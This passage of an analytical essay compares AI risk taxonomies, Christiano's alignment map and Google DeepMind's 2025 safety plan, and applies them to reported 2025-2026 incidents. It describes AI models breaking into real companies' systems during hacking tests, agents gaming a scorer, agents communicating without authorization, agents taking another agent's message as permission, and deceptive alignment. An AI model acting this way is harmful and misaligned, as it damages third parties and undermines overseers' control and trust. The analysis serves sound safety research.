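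### How near single/single alignment is to a solution

How much the dispute matters in practice depends partly on how much single/single work is left. If that work were almost finished, even someone who accepted all of Christiano's arguments would have reason to move on to multi/multi work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that it isn't almost finished. Its author thinks it very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, and that researchers have seen little evidence against this. The author also thinks alignment is probably not as hard as P versus NP, the best-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

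Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who makes the related point that people still have to do the work of solving a solvable problem. It also reports an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent with heavy investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. On that estimate, keeping the risk low would depend on governments as well as engineers, so even someone who worries only about the single/single problem needs many people to reach an agreement.

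## Google DeepMind's 2025 division of AGI risks

Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to prepare for harm that no single person or AI system causes. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, that gives this kind of harm its own category but does not address it. Its lead author, Shah, had commented on Christiano's map. The paper starts from a list of ways AI could do harm rather than from the goal of making AI go well.

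Shah and colleagues consider only severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. A self-driving car crash does not count, because fatal crashes already happen regularly and engineers can learn from each one. People must work out how to prevent severe harm before the first incident. Shah and colleagues leave it to society to decide exactly where severe harm begins.

### Who intended the harm, and who knew

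The paper describes four areas of risk:

- *Misuse:* a user deliberately has an AI cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker uses an AI to attack critical infrastructure.
- *Misalignment:* an AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it gives a confident answer that convinces the people checking it, although it knows the answer is wrong.
- *Mistakes:* an AI's actions over a short period directly cause harm, and the AI did not know that they would. For example, an AI running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage.
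- *Structural risks:* people, organizations and AI systems interact in a harmful way, and changing one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. For example, AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity has gradually lost control.

Suppose a city loses power. If a hacker told an AI to overload the lines, the cause is misuse. If the AI overloaded them to get a higher efficiency score, knowing that its developer would object, the cause is misalignment. If the AI overloaded a line that it had no way of knowing was worn out, the cause is a mistake. If dozens of power companies use AI systems that each trim a little spare capacity to keep prices low, until one hot day there is none left, the cause is structural. Each of these causes takes different work to prevent.

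Shah and colleagues grouped harms into areas by the measures that would prevent them, so one kind of outcome can appear in several areas. For example, an international report on AI safety had treated loss of human control as a single subject, but Shah and colleagues split it among three areas. People deliberately handing control to an AI is closest to misuse, an AI taking control against its developer's wishes is misalignment, and people gradually letting control slip away is a structural risk.

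The distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for an AI to "know" something. More exactly, the paper calls an AI misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or its training. The AI doesn't need to be able to put the reason into words. A loan-screening model is misaligned in this sense if it rejects more applicants from a minority because some part of it responds to their group. But an AI that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

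The paper attributes mistakes to a lack of information or capability, but its definition of intrinsic reasons is clearer for a lack of information than for a lack of capability. One of its examples of a mistake is an AI that took a sarcastic remark seriously and advised putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. The AI had the remark and misread it, so the fault was at least partly in the AI. Under the paper's definition, some failures of capability could therefore count as misalignment.

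### What the plan leaves out

The plan covers misuse and misalignment. In both, an adversary, either a person or an AI, may look for gaps in any protection. To prevent misuse, the company tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm and, if so, tries to keep bad actors from using that ability. This works only if other developers do the same, since a bad actor can switch to a less secure model.

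Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as it does against human ones, because mistakes involve no adversary. Such engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They suggest making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before it carries them out, and releasing it in stages. They make exceptions for AI doing original research, which might invent something disastrous without realizing it, and for armies under pressure from rivals, which might use AI despite the risk of mistakes.

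Those exceptions could be large. If Hägele and colleagues are right to expect something like industrial accidents from advanced AI, mistakes will be the more common problem. Shah and colleagues could accept this and still set mistakes aside, because common failures aren't necessarily severe. But their argument relies on companies continuing to take ordinary precautions, and competition can discourage these in companies as well as armies.

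The paper leaves out structural risks because each one may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer cannot create alone. Its examples include people preferring AI companions to real relationships and surveillance making dictatorships permanent. It also counts as structural most of the multi/multi failures in ARCHES, which Critch considered the largest part of the remaining danger. The paper argues that technical work still helps a little because it lets governments require AI to follow even vaguely worded rules, the same reason Shah had given Critch. It describes its technical plan as only half of the picture and governance as at least as important.

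### The plan for misalignment, beside outer and inner alignment

The plan aims first to train a model that pursues the intended goal, and then to limit the damage if that fails. For the training, developers find a way to judge the model's behavior accurately, use those judgments to train it, and look for unfamiliar situations where it still needs correcting.

People struggle to judge a model accurately when it knows more than they do. If an AI writes a contract several thousand pages long, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it. A second AI could search for flaws and show the lawyers the few lines that matter, which they could judge quickly. This idea is related to the better teacher on Christiano's map.

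Shah and colleagues also state what perfect judgment would achieve:

(overseers know everything the AI knew ∧ overseers always judge its outputs correctly) → no misalignment

This is a small tree within a list of risks, and its parts are together sufficient to avoid misalignment as the paper defines it. If the overseers know every reason behind an output and rightly approve of it, no objectionable reason is left. Neither condition can be fully met today. Even if both were met, the risk of mistakes would remain, since an AI might design a chemical compound with destructive properties that neither it nor its overseers had foreseen.

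The paper names two sources of misalignment, which roughly match failures of outer and inner alignment. Specification gaming occurs when the reward or training data encourage something the designers don't want. The other source is goal misgeneralization, the kind of failure seen in CoinRun. Better judgment mainly addresses specification gaming, and training on more varied situations mainly addresses goal misgeneralization.

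The paper does not assign every failure to just one of these categories. In one scenario, programmers review an AI's changes to their software and reward it according to how many they adopt. The AI learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. Once it has more freedom, it slips in a change that lets it install others without review. The scenario closely resembles the two that Shah had used to quiz alignment researchers. This time, he and his colleagues listed both a faulty reward and a faulty goal as possible causes, and cautioned that the two may not be clearly separable.

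Shah and colleagues are most worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want and deliberately takes power from people to achieve it. They think this requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and the ability to plan. Flawed rewards reinforce deception, and the AI happens to learn a goal that extends far beyond its training. Hubinger had held that deception is never an outer alignment problem. The two accounts are compatible if Hubinger is describing the finished model and Shah and colleagues are describing how it became deceptive. The second is more useful to an engineer who wants to prevent deception, because it gives a reason to repair the rewards too.

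Shah and colleagues thought that planning was very likely to emerge and that flawed rewards were hard to avoid. They were least sure about long-term goals, which they rated anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. In 2025 they knew of cases of goal misgeneralization, but none that had produced a long-term goal.

### Matching the areas to the 2019 branches

Three of the four areas seem to match branches of Christiano's 2019 map: misalignment matches alignment, mistakes match competence, and structural risks match coping with impacts. The map had no separate branch for misuse. A user's request for help with a poison could fall under any of these three branches, depending on whom the AI was supposed to serve. The 2025 paper uses the developer's intent as the standard, so it classifies the request as misuse.

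This choice also creates a gap. Suppose the head of an AI company orders its own model to help overthrow a government, and the model obeys. The harm was not against the developer's intent, so by the paper's wording it is neither misuse nor misalignment. It isn't a mistake either, because the model knew what it was doing. Nor is it structural, because one person's decision would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say their areas are not exhaustive. On Christiano's map, the coup would go under coping with impacts, a catch-all category.

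The areas also overlap. If a model knows that its developer forbids help with poisons and helps anyway, the conversation fits both misuse and misalignment. For mixed cases, the paper recommends combining the protections from each area.

Christiano's category of competence is much wider than the 2025 paper's category of mistakes, which covers only gaps in ability that could cause severe harm. The paper's category of misalignment, however, includes some errors that Christiano's does not. In one of the paper's examples, developers reward a share-trading AI for profits and penalize it only when they catch it trading on inside information. The AI might come to believe sincerely that its fraud is legitimate. If it is still trying to do what its operator wants, it is aligned by the 2018 definition, like the assistant who buys apples. Under the 2025 paper's definition it is misaligned, because its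 training produced the false belief.

Another scenario raises the question Dai and Christiano argued about, which is what "want" means. An AI helping to plan a city decides that every neighborhood should have the same layout. It fabricates polls and hides complaints, believing that people would agree with it if they knew better. Someone using "want" in an idealized sense could argue that the AI is trying to give people what they want. Shah and colleagues avoid this debate by asking whether the AI's designers would endorse its reasons, and they count the AI as misaligned.

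The plan also counts safeguards around a model as work on misalignment, although Christiano's 2018 definition excluded confinement.

The worst error on Christiano's list, an aligned assistant unwittingly building an unaligned AI, would count as a mistake in DeepMind's 2025 division. The plan doesn't cover mistakes, but it would cover the unaligned AI as soon as that AI existed. Shah and colleagues expect each generation of aligned AI to help align the next, and note that an aligned model would try its best at this but would also need competence to succeed.

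### Accidents, misuse and structure

The category of structural risk comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay published a few months before Christiano's talk. In it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Allan Dafoe later co-wrote the 2025 paper with Shah and others, which splits the old category of accidents into mistakes and misalignment. The split makes sense if an AI can be an adversary, because tests that catch mistakes may miss a system that behaves well only during tests.

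Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people who look for accidents or misuse usually examine only the last step before the harm and ask how one person, a criminal or a careless engineer, should have behaved differently. But sometimes the danger would be about the same whatever that person did. For example, railway timetables before the First World War were so tightly connected that European states had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped start and widen the war, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

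The essay's other main example is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an overly sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

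By the 2025 paper's wording, this crash was not structural, because leaving the brake on would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would answer that another engineer under the same pressure might also have turned the brake off. They offered structure as a way of looking at any incident, including those that seem to be accidents. Once structure is treated as a separate category of risk, a company can leave it out of a plan and so ignore the pressures that make the other three kinds of harm more likely.

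Negligence is also hard to place. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger objected to the same pair of categories, and one commenter took him to mean that much of the danger comes from negligent but unintended events. Shah replied that people do assign blame for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. The 2025 division drops the word "accident", but the problem remains because it classifies harm by what the user intended and what the AI knew, not by what the developer knew. If a company releases a grid AI despite warnings that it overloads lines, the resulting blackout still counts as the AI's mistake.

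### Listing risks and dividing a goal

Listing risks involves working out what could go wrong and who could stop it, while dividing a goal involves working out what has to be true for things to go well. The two methods lead to different jobs for people, even when they use the same words.

Shah and colleagues point out that never building AGI would remove every item on the list, but it would not make AI go well, because nobody would get the benefits. A tree with "making AI go well" at the top therefore has to include competence, while a list of risks covers it only where incompetence is dangerous. The 2025 plan has to add a separate condition that safety should not unduly reduce AI's benefits.

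Christiano's tree and DeepMind's list differ more sharply on the alignment tax. Christiano places getting developers to accept the tax in the alignment branch. On DeepMind's list, a company that skips precautions to keep up with its rivals is responding to incentives, so the problem is closest to a structural risk, which the plan doesn't cover. A company could therefore complete the whole plan and develop excellent methods without assigning anyone to make sure it uses them.

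A commenter on the paper's Alignment Forum announcement was happy with the plan, but thought that safety at Google DeepMind depended less on good plans than on whether its leaders would accept moderately costly measures. The commenter said the same of Anthropic.

### Critics and later revisions

The paper assumes that AI's abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast, but developers could first test their methods on slightly weaker systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, thought it fine to plan mainly for this case but wanted at least a rough plan for a sudden jump. Somebody has to decide in advance who may stop the work and what happens next, because there will be little time and strong pressure to continue. A reader of the post suspected that a company would ignore or amend its safety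 plan whenever it got in the way of more capable AI.

In *Import AI 407*, Clark (2025) praised Google DeepMind for being honest about misalignment but was puzzled that such statements got so little attention. He compared them to a carmaker's announcement that its trucks sometimes broke the speed limit when they thought nobody was watching, and that no one was sure why.

A more theoretical criticism concerns the boundary between the two areas the plan does cover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although techniques without this effect are possible in principle. For example, if a method can train a model to meet any target, a thief who steals the model can use the same method to give it a new target. If they are right, a company can't judge its progress in the two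 areas separately, because an advance in one may set back the other.

Google DeepMind has since revised its rules more than its theory. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets levels of ability at which a model needs extra protection. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior on a large scale. It also extended the rules to models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. The new level treats manipulation as a kind of misuse, so it does not cover Dai's other worry, that helpful AI could lead its own users astray without anyone intending it.

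The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse and a second kind of risk that combines misalignment with the ability to do AI research. A model that could replace any team of Google's capability researchers at a similar cost would reach the highest level. Such a model could increase misuse, misalignment and structural risks all at once, so asking who intended the harm would not help decide when the model needs protection. The framework mentions structural risks only as something this ability could worsen, and it has no category for mistakes. It still refers readers to the 2025 paper for examples of safeguards.

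An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but calls its governance section thin. It also objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. *Google DeepMind has a plan to protect itself* (Kahn, June 2026) reports on a further plan, which assumes some of the company's own AI agents will be misaligned.

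In September 2026 the company also began publishing on subjects that the 2025 plan had set aside. One of the first essays from its new DeepMind Institute evaluates eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI. The essays are for the public and do not bind the company, whereas its Framework is meant to.

Shah and Anca Dragan, another author of the 2025 paper, contributed an essay on keeping AI's written reasoning open to inspection for signs of deception. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, they warned that competition may weaken companies' motive to preserve this transparency and suggested that regulation could help. They describe a misalignment risk with a structural cause.

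## Three incidents of 2025 and 2026 placed on the map

Between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported several cases in which their AI models broke into the computer systems of real organizations. Investigators of the 2026 cases could read what the models had written while working. Anthropic could also rerun a model from the middle of an incident with one fact changed. This evidence should give people as good a chance as they have anywhere of telling a failure of intent from a failure of competence.

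### Claude and the internet it called a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in an exercise about a fictional company. The testers told each model it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

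Suppose a model sincerely believes that every machine it can reach is part of an exercise, and breaks into one that belongs to a stranger. By Christiano's 2018 definition, the model is aligned because it was trying to do what its operator wanted (here Anthropic, both developer and user) but was wrong about the world, like the assistant who buys apples. Anthropic leaned toward this view at first. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases and judged them closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September because it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

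Anthropic found two faults instead. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software on the open internet and got into a security company's database.

Two experiments suggest that ignorance does not explain what Mythos 5 did, because the model could tell real systems from simulated ones but mostly did not use that ability. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions.

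In the other experiment, the researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time, the same as before. If a false belief had been causing the behavior, weakening the belief should have made the behavior less frequent. The model gave up its original plan only after an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22 percent of reruns.

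At one point the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target belonged to a real outsider, and it answered 5 percent. They asked why it was going ahead, and it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent at most, adding that its next step was harmless in itself. By Christiano's rule for when an assistant should check with its operator, even the lower figure was too high to ignore. Suppose that attacking a stranger is 1,000 times as bad for the operator as leaving an exercise unfinished. Then the expected harm from going on, compared with the cost of stopping, is

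0.05 × 1,000 = 50 times as large at 5 percent

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 times as large at 1 percent

Christiano counted bad judgment about when to ask as an honest error, so this calculation doesn't prove that the model had bad motives. Its answers to follow-up questions are stronger evidence. When researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing after it had admitted that it might be doing real harm, it took back the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 percent.

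This is the best reason for calling the behavior misaligned. An assistant that wants to do what H wants also wants to find out whether it has misunderstood H's wishes. If its errors nearly always favor finishing the task, then it is probably trying to finish the task and respecting H's wishes only when they don't interfere.

However, people who mean well also explain away bad news, and one could call that a flaw in thinking rather than in motive. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest, and its attempts to read the model's internal states gave only weak hints of hidden doubt. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent if the model had taken three more turns since. That looks as much like losing track of the instruction as pursuing a settled goal. Anthropic's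 verdict is sound by the company's own standard, which is whether a model behaved as it should, but only probably right by Christiano's definition.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognized that the company it had found was real but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still interacted with the company's systems in about two thirds of reruns. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23 percent, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the person running the test reduced it to zero. So the model was acting on a belief about permission, as an aligned assistant would if it had misunderstood an instruction. But the misunderstanding was careless, because the model questioned its permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns. Whenever the researchers asked who had given permission,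 it conceded that nobody had.

The other two models would probably have done less harm if they had been able to quit. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the quit command didn't work. An internal research model lost access to its assigned target and looked elsewhere. In reruns where the researchers gave it a way to report a broken task without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing the target. It was less cautious without that option. In the incident, it stopped when it recognized a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns from that point.

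### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the models had not chosen their own goal. OpenAI had given them the test and had deliberately removed or reduced some of their usual limits. But the break-in was the models' idea, just as the theft is the assistant's idea if H sends it to get apples and it steals them from a neighbor.

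In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. A hyperfocused model might not realize that OpenAI would object, which would be a failure of competence, or it might realize this and carry on, which would be a failure of intent. Hua and Singh's *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put this question at the top of a list for OpenAI. They proposed telling the model that researchers would be watching it closely. If it then misbehaved less, that would be evidence that it had known it was doing something the researchers didn't want.

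The test is clever, though its results could be hard to interpret. If the warning made no difference, the model might not have known, or it might have known and not cared who was watching. If the warning did help, it might have worked by telling the model something new about what the researchers wanted. Several of the other questions would help to place the failure more exactly:

| Question about the model | Answer | Branch |
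|---|---|---|
| Did it know that OpenAI did not want this? | No | Competence |
| Did it know that OpenAI did not want this? | Yes | Intent alignment |
| Was it driven by reward? | Yes, and training had rewarded cheating | Outer alignment |
| Was it driven by reward? | No, it had a goal that training was not meant to teach | Objective robustness |
| Would it sabotage safety research? | Yes, to protect a goal of its own | Objective robustness, and inner alignment if it plans toward that goal |

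Hua and Singh also wanted to know how far the model would go to claim success, for example if it had to keep a simulated hospital's beds at a certain occupancy rate. Another experiment would convince the model that a new law could get it deleted for hacking outside companies. These experiments measure how dangerous the model is and whether threats deter it, but they provide little evidence about which branch has failed.

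Three outside researchers soon answered much of the first question. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI on behalf of Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had made clear that the agents should solve each task in one particular way. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

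That is a failure of intent alignment, and the evidence is more direct than for Mythos 5, because these agents had stated what their operator wanted before they ignored it. But the finding about what the agents knew comes from AI-assisted searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it doesn't show how many of the 700 knew. A search of all the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

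Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60 percent mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first said that the agents were after the test's solutions. Many agents already had the right answer through a simpler form of cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got it. It didn't, and the attack did nothing for their scores. The agents therefore failed in competence as well as in intent. Agents that understood the scorer better might have left Hugging Face alone and cheated quietly, which would have been less harmful but no more aligned.

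OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned and identifies four patterns behind them, which belong in different parts of the map:

- *Reward hacking.* Attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more common during training, and the training reinforced them. This is mainly an outer alignment failure.
- *Persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.* No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping, which suggests that it sees this too as partly a problem with the rewards.
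- *Unauthorized communication.* OpenAI believes this habit spread from training in which it had allowed agents to work together, so it looks like a failure of objective robustness.
- *Adopting other agents' goals.* One agent hesitated to harm a real company's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this for authorization.

The last pattern requires more than one AI system, so it is hard to place in Hubinger's diagram. Critch and Krueger would call the arrangement single/multi delegation, since one company was in charge of many agents. The pattern also complicates the question about reward. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others, which is odd behavior for a model trying only to raise its own score.

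### Serving the user and defying the developer

In both 2026 cases the developer was also the user, so there was little doubt about whose wishes counted, but in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the developer and the user were opponents. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own, acting on the false premise that it was helping a cybersecurity firm test defenses.

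As with the user who asked for help with a poison, whether Claude was aligned depends on who counts as its operator. If the operator is the user, Claude was aligned, and the harm belongs under coping with impacts. If it is Anthropic, Claude failed its operator. This looks like a failure of competence, because Claude was too easily fooled by a false story. But if Claude had good reason to doubt the story and carried on anyway, as Mythos 5 later did, the failure would be one of intent. Researchers could test this in the same way, by showing the requests to fresh copies of the model and asking whether the requests looked like defensive work.

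Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) treats the case as misuse. It would also count as misuse under Google DeepMind's 2025 division of risks, since a user deliberately caused harm against the developer's intent. Classifying the case this way identifies the guilty party, but not whether the model failed the developer through its motives or its judgment.

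If the user counts as the operator when user and developer disagree, a model that refuses to spy is misaligned, and a developer that teaches it to refuse makes it less aligned. Treating the developer as the operator works better here. Anthropic wants Claude to help its customers within limits, as most employees do, so a model that helps a real security firm and turns away spies is doing what its operator wants in both cases.

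The developer's intent is a bad measure of alignment when the developer is doing wrong. If a company head orders a model to help overthrow a government, a model that obeys is perfectly aligned by that measure. Alignment could instead be measured against the wishes of society at large, but society doesn't have a single set of wishes, and the problem becomes one of many people delegating to an AI they share. Anthropic's practice of judging Claude by a written constitution partly solves this, because a user can't change the document in the middle of a conversation, although Anthropic can still change it.

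Treating the developer as the operator seems the most workable choice for the cases developers meet most often, as long as people remember that "aligned" then means aligned with a company. Such cases are no longer rare. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including surveillance, fraud and attempts to influence public opinion.

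### A procedure for placing an incident

An investigator who wants to place an incident on the map can take four steps:

1. **Decide whose wishes count.** Name the operator and write down what that party wanted. If the user and developer disagreed, go through the next two steps once for each.
2. **Find out what the system believed,** both about the world and about the operator's wishes. If it knew that the operator would object and went ahead, intent alignment failed. If it did not know, go on to step 3.
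3. **Check whether it ignored evidence.** Show the same evidence to a fresh copy, and rerun the incident with the false belief corrected. If the copy makes the same error and the correction changes the behavior, the system probably made an honest mistake, which is a failure of competence. If the copy sees the truth and the correction changes little, the belief was probably an excuse, and the failure is one of intent.
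4. **Ask who intended the harm.** If a person did, the incident is also misuse, whatever the earlier steps found. If nobody did, look at the rewards, the instructions and the test setup.

The two tests in step 3 can disagree. Opus 4.7 stopped when it learned that it had no permission, which suggests an honest mistake, but it could have worked this out by considering one obvious question. The results are also percentages, so someone has to decide how large a change in behavior counts. For Mythos 5, the answer depends on how bluntly the researchers corrected the belief, since strong hints had no effect and a plain statement mostly worked.

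Some causes lie outside the model. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, one team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how much it mattered. Fixing either problem would have prevented harm without making any model better aligned.

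The procedure works least well when many agents take part. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents wrote that the attack was unauthorized but joined it anyway, at least one mistook another agent's message for permission, and a few refused to take part. An investigator can place each agent on the map, but they don't all belong in the same box.
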